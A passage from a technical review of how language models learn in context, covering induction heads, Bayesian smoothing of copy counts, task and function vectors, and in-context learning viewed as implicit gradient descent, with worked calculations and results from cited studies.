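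At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better on a set of simple function-like tasks and depended more on its induction heads. Removing the top 2% in each layer lowered its score by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained partly on copying strings. Sabry and Belz conclude that a visible induction pattern does not establish that behaviour depends on it. Results from their smaller models support this better than those from the largest, because at 1 billion weights the natural-text model also had the earliest and strongest early peaks of induction activity. The copying strings also replaced some natural text, which may have lowered performance for reasons unrelated to induction.

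### How copying could sustain a character

Suppose a prompt contains four questions with answers in a pirate's voice. Three answers begin with "Arr" and one with "Aye". When the model starts its fifth answer, an induction head attends to the tokens that opened the earlier ones and raises the logits of "Arr" and "Aye". If the model writes "Arr", the head can then copy what followed "Arr" earlier. The fifth answer becomes part of the context and provides another match for the sixth. This rule for reusing phrases would be enough to make the answers read as a consistent character.

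Copying plausibly explains catchphrases, layout and sentence openings, but it explains opinions less well. The keen-reader prompts had equal numbers of Yes and No answers, so a head that only tallied the earlier answers would favour neither. To favour one, it would have to match the new statement with earlier ones, but the new statement's wording had not appeared before.

Looser matching might be enough. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads find an earlier item that merely resembles the current one and predict something similar to what followed it. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching words of a sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour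 and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This second head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

In the same way, a head might match "The library is my favourite building" with the earlier statement "Time spent reading books is time well spent" and copy the "Yes" that followed it. The network would need to represent what the statements mean, but not who is making them.

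There is good evidence that models can copy meaning separately from wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from *concept induction heads*, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Removing the token-copying heads stopped it from copying nonsense text. With 32 of them removed, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and leaving out "not without pleasure". A model playing a character could therefore keep returning to the same subjects in new words.

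### Copying a role instead of a word

Some heads match on the role a token plays. Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a rule and asked it to finish a third (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). For the rule ABA, the prompt might be "cup road cup", "leaf sand leaf", "moon chair", and the answer is "moon". The tokens were random and none appeared in more than one example, so an ordinary induction head would have nothing to match. The model was right 95% of the time.

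Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads at work:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example. At the second "cup", they attend to the first one and record its place in the example, which marks the token as an A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* attend to the ends of the earlier examples. Both examples end in an A, so these heads predict an A.
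3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up which token is the A in the unfinished example, and raise the logit of "moon".

To check this, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same token was an A in one and a B in the other. Moving the relevant activations from one prompt to the other changed the model's answer as the three-step account predicts. When they removed heads from any of the three groups, starting with the most influential, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers, it fell to zero only when almost no heads were left.

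Heads' scores for symbolic induction had almost no correlation with their scores for ordinary induction (0.13), so mostly different heads perform the two tasks. The symbolic heads are largely the same ones that produce function vectors. Their output retained some information about the particular tokens, so the abstraction was imperfect.

If an induction head could match on an abstract pattern such as "the third item is the same as the first", it might also match on "the kind of thing this speaker would say". Earlier layers would first have to work out what kind of speaker it was. This kind of copying would therefore depend on a representation of the character, so it would not be an alternative to the idea that the model infers a character.

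### When the answer is not in the prompt

All of these circuits end by copying something from the prompt or producing something closely related, such as a translation. Even the symbolic heads lead to a token in the unfinished example. But a model playing a character often has to answer questions when the prompt contains nothing to copy. For example, Andreas's "Professor Smith" prompt made answers more truthful even though it contained none of those answers.

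The nearest direct test, in Şahin, Feucht and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), used tasks such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the model has to recall the answer, Cairo, from its weights. They trained two models, each with 1 billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they ignored errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair (31.7% of all tokens), so training did little to encourage copying.

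By the end of training, the model with suppressed copying was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Across 34 tasks like the one about capitals, however, it scored 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's success came from copying answers that appeared among the examples. When the researchers excluded such cases, the model with suppressed copying scored higher, with 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%. In a shorter run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying, so the drop in copying did not come simply from having fewer tokens to learn from.

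Şahin and colleagues also measured how much better the ordinary model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, counting only tokens that copying could not predict. This advantage did not jump early in training. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to have come mostly from the model learning to copy, and it is weak evidence that other kinds of in-context learning emerged at the same time.

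The experiment is limited by very low scores on some tasks, around 5% for translation, and by the weak induction heads that remained in the second model. It also tested tasks rather than characters. But whether the answer is the capital of Egypt or a pirate's view of income tax, the prompt indicates what kind of answer to give and the weights have to supply the content. Copying could keep the pirate saying "Arr", but something else would have to produce his opinion on tax.

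### When counting is Bayesian inference

An induction head may find several earlier matches that were followed by different tokens. If it attends to them equally, its output reflects the share of matches that each token followed. "Arr" opened three of the four earlier answers, so its share is 0.75. A Bayesian would be more cautious after only four observations, but a small change to the counting rule gives exactly the Bayesian answer.

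Suppose V different tokens can follow the current one, with unknown probabilities θ₁ to θ_V. A *symmetric Dirichlet prior* is a standard way to express ignorance about such a list. It gives each possible list a weight proportional to

θ₁^(a−1) × θ₂^(a−1) × … × θ_V^(a−1)

When a = 1, every list is equally plausible. If token i has followed the current one nᵢ times, the likelihood of these observations is the product of the terms θᵢ^nᵢ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to

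θ₁^(n₁+a−1) × θ₂^(n₂+a−1) × … × θ_V^(n_V+a−1)

This is another Dirichlet distribution, with nᵢ + a in place of a. The average value of each θᵢ under a Dirichlet distribution is its own parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. If N is the total number of matches and n is the count for one token, the probability that this token comes next is therefore

(n + a) / (N + aV)

The Bayesian prediction adds *a* imaginary sightings of every token to the real counts, then takes each token's share of the total. Statisticians call this smoothing. If "Arr" followed in three of four matches, there are four possible tokens and *a* = 1, the probability of "Arr" is 4/8, or 0.50. "Aye" gets 0.25, and the two tokens that have never followed get 0.125 each, whereas raw copying would give them zero. The prior matters less as evidence grows. If "Arr" followed in 30 of 40 matches, the formula gives it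 0.70, closer to its raw share of 0.75.

Transformers can learn this calculation. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from random Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context. Early in training, it gave every token equal probability. Then it predicted tokens according to how common they were in the sequence, and after a plateau it switched abruptly to predicting from how often each token had followed the current one. By the end, its attention pattern matched the two-head circuit and its predictions were close to the Bayesian optimum, which a one-layer network's predictions never were.

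The circuit that Edelman and colleagues built by hand gives only raw shares, so it doesn't show where the imaginary sightings come from. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that they can come from the marker that many models place at the start of every text. Suppose this marker carries an even mixture of all V tokens and gets aV times as much attention as a single match. In the pirate example, aV is 4, so the marker gets half the attention and each of the four real matches gets an eighth. The three "Arr" matches contribute 3/8 and the marker contributes a quarter of its half, or 1/8, for a total of 0.50, the same as the Bayesian answer.

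D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks with such a marker, and these networks came close to the optimum and divided their attention as the proof predicts. But the researchers had set the marker's code to the even mixture in advance, and an ordinary language model might not learn such a marker. When contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations, the trained networks also gave some weight to partial matches and did better than every fixed value of a that the researchers compared.

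For this kind of source, an induction circuit is one way to compute the answer given by Bayes' rule. But the latent variable here is only a table of which token follows which, and inferring a speaker would give different results. If a prompt repeats one pirate sentence ten times, it counts as ten observations under the counting rule, but the nine exact repeats add little evidence about who is speaking.

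The two kinds of inference also predict different curves. Under the counting rule, with four possible tokens and a = 1, the probability of a token that follows every match is 25% before any matches, 40% after one, 50% after two, 63% after four and 75% after eight. Each match adds less than the one before, so smoothed counting alone cannot produce the slow start of the S-shaped curves in the ghost-story example and in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues. Induction heads in a full language model could still contribute to such a curve by steadily changing the logits.

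## Task vectors: switching by a compact internal code

In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the two examples show that the task is to name a country's capital. If the network could summarise them in one vector, its later layers would need only that vector and the word "Egypt". Researchers call such a summary a *task vector*. They borrowed the name from earlier work on differences between two models' weights, but these vectors come from a model's activations while it reads a prompt.

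### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. Early layers turn the examples S into a vector θ, and later layers apply θ to the query x:

θ = A(S), then answer = f(x, θ)

In an ordinary prompt, every layer can read both the examples and the query, so the stages are hard to tell apart. Hendel and colleagues separated them with a dummy query:

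1. Run the model on the examples and an unrelated query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow after some middle layer L.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If θ holds the task, the model answers "Yellow".

The recorded state cannot contain the answer for corn, because the first prompt never mentions corn. The later layers cannot attend to the examples either, because the second prompt has none.

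Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompts. Without the vector, the same short prompts reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples named the next letter and the vector was for capitalising letters, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. The last stage of the computation therefore seems to depend mainly on the vector, even when the prompt contains examples of a different task.

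### Building a function vector from a few heads

A whole hidden state contains much besides the task. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task information and built a *function vector* from those heads alone. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each task, run the model on few-shot prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
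2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot: slow, fast: cold", so that they no longer show the task. Record the probability of the correct answer to the query.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the correct answer is that head's causal effect.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over all tasks and rank the heads.
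5. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of the top-ranked heads.

If ā(ℓ,j) is the average output of head j in layer ℓ on prompts for task t, the function vector is

v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ,j), summed over the top-ranked heads

The same heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ. GPT-J needed 10 of its 448 heads, and the largest Llama 2 model used 100 of 5,120. These heads are mostly in the middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

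The researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. It includes only queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so accuracy here measures how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

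| Model and prompt | No vector | Average hidden state added | Function vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no examples | 8.2% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B), shuffled examples | 52.3% | – | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors raised accuracy to 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the large Llama 2 model. They also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J never produced the antonym of x when given "When I think of x, I usually", where x stands for a word, but with the antonym vector it did so 61.1% of the time. With the French vector, it completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

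Ranking heads by causal effect requires many runs of the model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports comparable transfer from heads chosen in a single run by how far each departs from its average behaviour. The vectors therefore do not depend on one particular search method.

### A stored routine or the peak of a posterior

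Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which lets one part of the program call a procedure stored elsewhere. On this reading, the network learned routines for finding antonyms, recalling capitals and so on during training, and the examples produce a code that selects one of them. The network need not assign probabilities to the routines it doesn't use. Heads could form the code by averaging what they extract from each example, without comparing hypotheses.

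Task vectors could explain how the model replies to a statement with no match in the prompt, which copying does not explain. A code for "answer as a keen reader would" could guide the reply, just as a code for capitals leads to "Cairo". But the experiments that extracted these codes used short tasks, mostly with one-word answers, and did not test characters such as the keen reader.

Some task vectors seem to have parts that researchers can recombine. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the first country's capital and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten ordinary examples and 15% with a vector extracted directly from the combined task. The same arithmetic failed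 for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% for ordinary examples. If a task vector only pointed to one complete routine, there would be no reason to expect this arithmetic to work for any task.

All these results are compatible with a Bayesian account in which the code is the outcome of an inference. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, treat the task code as the latent variable in the posterior predictive. If nearly all the posterior probability falls on one code, the average prediction over codes is close to the prediction from that code alone, and a task vector could be the posterior's peak.

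Accuracy can hardly distinguish the two readings. Suppose the examples leave an 80% probability that the task is antonyms and a 20% probability that it is translation into French, and that the model gives the correct word for a given task a probability of 90%. For the query "hot", the Bayesian average gives "cold" 72% and "chaud" 18%, while the antonym code alone gives "cold" 90% and "chaud" almost nothing, so both predict "cold". Ten clear examples would concentrate the posterior so much that even the probabilities would nearly match, and most extraction experiments use prompts of that kind.

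The compactness of task vectors is no evidence against the Bayesian account either. For a coin of unknown bias, two numbers, the counts of heads and tails, determine the whole posterior. A vector with thousands of entries could easily encode more than the single most probable task. A network could also keep other candidate tasks represented by mixing their task vectors in proportion to their posterior probabilities. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that language models can perform several in-context tasks simultaneously.

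This flexibility makes the Bayesian reply easy to give, so it needs support from tests of probabilities on ambiguous prompts. Kwon and colleagues took a step toward such tests by measuring how far predictions made with a vector diverge from few-shot predictions over all possible labels. For four existing kinds of vector, in two models with seven and eight billion weights, smaller divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. They then designed a vector to reduce the divergence, which improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods. The posterior formula motivated their work, but they did not test whether any vector changes with the evidence as a posterior should.

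### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Either induction heads or the heads behind function vectors could be the main mechanism of few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, from the usual test on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which is the causal effect from Todd and colleagues' procedure. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

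Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

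Removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information, so Yin and Steinhardt ran each ablation twice, once on the top-ranked heads of one type and once leaving out any that were also in the top 2% of the other type. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

In both versions, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two types were about equally important only in the smallest model.

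The pattern was different for Olsson and colleagues' token-loss measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. The two measures therefore track different abilities, which fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that the early jump in the token-loss measure came mostly from copying.

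The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot prompts but select induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by ranking and testing the heads on different tasks. Their results may also explain why removing 1% of induction heads did great harm in Crosbie and Shutova's ablations, since some of those heads may also have acted as function-vector heads. This explanation is less convincing for Crosbie and Shutova's repeated-letter task, where blocking only the induction pattern of attention did nearly as much damage as removing the heads.

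Training records suggest that function-vector heads often develop from induction heads. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head made the opposite change. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving as function-vector heads strengthened.

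Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations. Induction may be a simple early mechanism that a more effective one later replaces, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The ablations count against the second explanation, because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal on their own.

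In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablations on models built in three ways (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and about three billion weights. A *depth-grown* model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of layers during training. A *looped* model had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

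In all three models, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, and removing induction heads did more harm to the token measure. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads again developed later than induction heads. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

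With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing as the text went on. Losing induction heads eventually did more harm in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. So the division of labour between the two types of head seems robust, but how much each type contributes depends on how the developers built the model and how much of the text it has processed.

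### Whether instructions and examples produce one code

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task. If a network infers one latent variable and stores it in one place, either prompt should produce nearly the same internal code. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from instructions.

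An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so the researchers compared each instruction with text that gave no information about the task: strings of tokens as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%.

But most of the heads were different. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in the three-billion-parameter models and four in the eight-billion-parameter models. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, and the overlap is small but well above chance. The activations of the shared heads also became more similar in later layers, which is consistent with separate routes gradually converging.

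Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as expected if they held different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector. Vectors built from the instruction heads' activity on examples mostly lost less accuracy than vectors built from the example heads' activity on instructions. The instruction heads therefore contribute more to processing examples than the example heads do to processing instructions.

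Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a common code that their method missed. Their results count against a single set of heads carrying the inferred task for every kind of prompt. The results do not refute the Bayesian account of the model's output, because two separate routes can supply evidence to the same later calculation, or even produce consistent predictions without joining.

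Function vectors also depend on the format of the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, such as antonym and cause–effect, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors from the same question format had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. Todd and colleagues had found that their vectors still worked when the template changed, but those changes were mostly to labels and punctuation.

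Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that produced similar outputs for prompts showing the same relation, even when the prompts had different formats. They summed the outputs of these heads to get *concept vectors*. In each of the four models, at most four of the top 20 concept-vector heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads.

Function vectors and concept vectors had different effects on a prompt with three antonym examples, then two French translations, then the word "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". An antonym function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French questions raised the probability of the beginnings of French words such as "doux", and the one from multiple-choice questions raised that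 of the opening bracket of an answer like "(a)" by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same three formats all raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

The format-independent heads look more like a representation of the inferred task, but they have little causal effect on their own. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, and could only strengthen a task already present. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that they may be a backup circuit with no role in ordinary predictions. The first possibility would fit the Bayesian account well, but the experiments do not show that one set of heads feeds the other.

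A Bayesian could also point out that format is part of the latent variable. An ideal predictor must distinguish "antonyms as multiple choice" from "antonyms as open questions" because they require different next tokens. This explains why the vectors differ, but not why they have so little in common when both must identify the same relation.

### What one vector cannot express

Some tasks may need more than one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. They derived this from a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. A single blended example with input a and output b gives that network the rule

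W = b aᵀ

The rule multiplies b by how far a query lies along a, so every possible output is on the line through b.

Some tasks work in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". If x and y stand for the two forms of a letter, the rule W must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x. With a single vector, both outputs lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice must return the original letter, so c² = 1. A single vector could therefore express copying (y = x) or reversal (y = −x), but no other two-way exchange.

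Tests on Llama-7B with ten examples agreed with this surprisingly well:

| Task | Few-shot accuracy | Task-vector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to capital | 100% | 91% |
| Capital to lowercase | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions | 100% | 55% |
| Singular and plural, both directions | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian, both directions | 70% | 47% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

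On the two-way case task, the model with the vector could find the right letter but not the right case. Dong and colleagues attribute the better results on copying and antonyms to the two exceptions in their proof, treating an antonym as a word's vector reversed. Another explanation, based on the stored-routine reading, is that a model may well have one routine for opposites, while swapping case could require two routines and a choice between them. Either way, the model gets every letter right with the ordinary few-shot prompt, so it must use information from the examples that the extracted vector leaves out.

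Inserting several vectors improves performance slightly more than inserting one. In Llama-13B, prompts with four examples scored 67.2% on two-way tasks. One vector at the last arrow raised this to 70.4%, and a separate vector at every arrow raised it to 72.5%.

An extracted vector may also do badly because the extraction was poor. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make the model answer queries correctly without examples, keeping the model's weights fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, these learned vectors outperformed Hendel's and Todd's vectors at every layer, and in early layers they matched or exceeded few-shot prompting. They also did better on a task that required longer answers favouring short-term rewards, which is closer to adopting a character than to solving a word puzzle. Learned vectors show what the later layers can do with a suitable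 input, but they are weaker evidence about what a prompt normally produces, because they were trained on correct answers.

The learned vectors also complicate the idea that a task vector calls a stored routine. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose their effect when inserted late, and inferred that they trigger complex, nonlinear processing in the remaining layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues got useful results even when they inserted learned vectors late, and found that later layers transform a vector in a largely linear way. These layers mainly rotate a vector inserted early towards the directions for suitable answers, and stretch one inserted late. Part of the effect may therefore be simply to make words of the right kind more likely.

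That boost cannot be the whole effect. When Todd and colleagues built a new vector that favoured the same top 100 words as the antonym vector, accuracy without examples was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. A vector built to match the probabilities of the entire vocabulary reached 39.6%. The effect must also depend on the query, since raising the logits of every capital city would not make "Cairo" the answer for Egypt.

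## In-context learning as implicit gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the network's errors on some examples, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. Some researchers think a model does something equivalent as it reads a prompt, adjusting temporary weights that exist only in its activations while its permanent weights stay fixed. Dong and colleagues' rule for a task vector, W = b aᵀ, has this form because, up to a scaling factor, it is the matrix that gradient descent reaches from zero after one step on the single example (a, b).

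### One step by hand

Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input q, and the task is to find a weight w for which w × x predicts y. The squared-error loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its slope at w is the average of (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ over the examples. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, by the slope times a step size η. If w starts at zero, each error is just −yᵢ, so one step gives

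w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for the new input is

w q = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ q)

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) shows that one attention head can compute this sum. A head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* at each position, then adds up the *values* at those positions, weighted by how well the keys match. If the query is q, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ, each match is the product xᵢ q. A final matrix multiplies the weighted sum by the constant η/N, which gives the prediction without the head having to store w.

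Unlike an ordinary head, this one has no softmax, which makes it *linear attention*. The construction also assumes that each token holds both an x and its y. It works for vectors too. If the starting weight is not zero, the values are the current errors instead of the yᵢ. Stacking several layers gives several steps of gradient descent.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum of yᵢ xᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10. Starting from a weight of zero, a step of 1/3 gives a weight of (1/3)/2 × 10 = 5/3. For a query of 3, this one step moves the prediction from 0 to 5. The examples follow y = 2x, so the correct answer is 6.

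### Why one matching answer proves little

Ridge regression, a different algorithm, gives the same answer. It finds the weight that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)² + w² when the penalty is 1. The solution is

w = Σ yᵢ xᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 1)

For the same examples, this is 10/(5 + 1) = 5/3, and the prediction is again 5. The ridge solution is also the Bayesian answer if the prior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each y has normal noise of variance 1. The log posterior is then −½ times the ridge loss, plus a constant, so it peaks at the ridge solution. Because the posterior is normal, its peak is also its mean.

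The answers agree only because η/N happens to equal 1/(Σ xᵢ² + 1), which is 1/6 for these examples. Other examples from the same rule separate them:

| Examples | Weight after one gradient step of 1/3 | Ridge or Bayesian weight | Predictions for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5 and 5 |
| (1, 2), (1, 2) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 and 4 |
| (3, 6), (6, 12) | 15 | 1.96 | 45 and 5.9 |

The gradient step multiplies by a fixed constant, while ridge regression adjusts to the size of the inputs. A researcher who tested a network only on the first row could not tell which algorithm the network used. The Bayesian calculation also gives the uncertainty about w (a variance of 1/6 in the first row and 1/3 in the second), whereas a gradient step gives only a single estimate of w.

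### What trained networks learn

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks to see whether training would produce their construction. Each task had a new random set of target weights and ten examples with ten inputs each. The trained layer's error matched that of one gradient step with the best fixed step size.

Different algorithms can produce similar outputs, so von Oswald and colleagues ran more tests. When they used inputs larger than any in training (third row of the table), the layer's error grew in the same way as a gradient step's. They also averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale, and the averaged weights worked as well as either set. The evidence that this small network performs gradient descent is very strong.

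Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer to speed up learning. But with five layers, averaging the trained and hand-built weights increased the error, and networks with softmax attention matched the construction less closely. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) cites a finding by Akyürek and colleagues that small models behave like gradient descent on such tasks and larger ones like least squares, which is ridge regression without a penalty. The range of regression tasks in training also affects which algorithm a network learns.

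Unlike language models, all these networks were trained on pairs of inputs and answers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item was a vector that depended on the previous one through a matrix, which the network had to infer from the sequence.

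The first layer learned to combine each item with its predecessor, which turned the sequence into pairs of inputs and targets. Later layers used these pairs to improve the prediction step by step. In seven-layer networks, the error fell with context length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a tuned gradient-based algorithm. The paper calls this process a *mesa-optimizer*, an optimizer that a network acquires through training.

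An induction circuit also starts by combining neighbouring items, but it then copies from the closest match. This copying requires the softmax to concentrate attention on a few positions, whereas fitting a rule uses all the pairs and works with linear attention. When the researchers replaced softmax attention with linear attention in a layer after the first, the error barely changed, provided that the vectors had enough dimensions. Copying from the best match is therefore a poor explanation of what these networks do.

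The trained networks could also solve regression problems from a prompt, although the first few examples made their predictions worse. The networks had learned to pair every item with the next one, so they also paired each answer with the unrelated question that followed it. This might help explain why GPT-3 translated worse after one example than after none, but the evidence comes from small networks and synthetic data.

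### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a sum of terms eᵢ xᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is an error signal. Applied to a query q, this change gives Σ eᵢ (xᵢᵀ q), which is linear attention with the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues use this equation to interpret a model's attention to the examples in its prompt as a change to the weights it would use without them.

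The reverse reading drops the softmax, which real models use. It also does not show that the values are errors on any task, because the equation holds for any set of vectors. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" by analogy, so their argument depends on experiments.

"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" compared prompting with fine-tuning on six classification datasets, using two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Both methods used the same examples, at most 32. Fine-tuning went through them once and changed only the matrices that produce attention keys and values. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about 0 for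 random changes.

The accuracy figures make the overlap less impressive. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. A method that is right so often will get most of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, even if it works differently. In-context learning beat fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the overlap measure ignores the many queries that only in-context learning got right.

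Dai and colleagues also built a model whose attention imitates momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging over recent steps. This change raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. But it also gives recent tokens more weight, which is known to help language models anyway, so the improvement only weakly supports the theory.

### Similarity in an untrained model

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the similarity scores and found that rescaling the attention outputs before comparing them could make unrelated changes look similar. Two random changes of the right size would score 0.25. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

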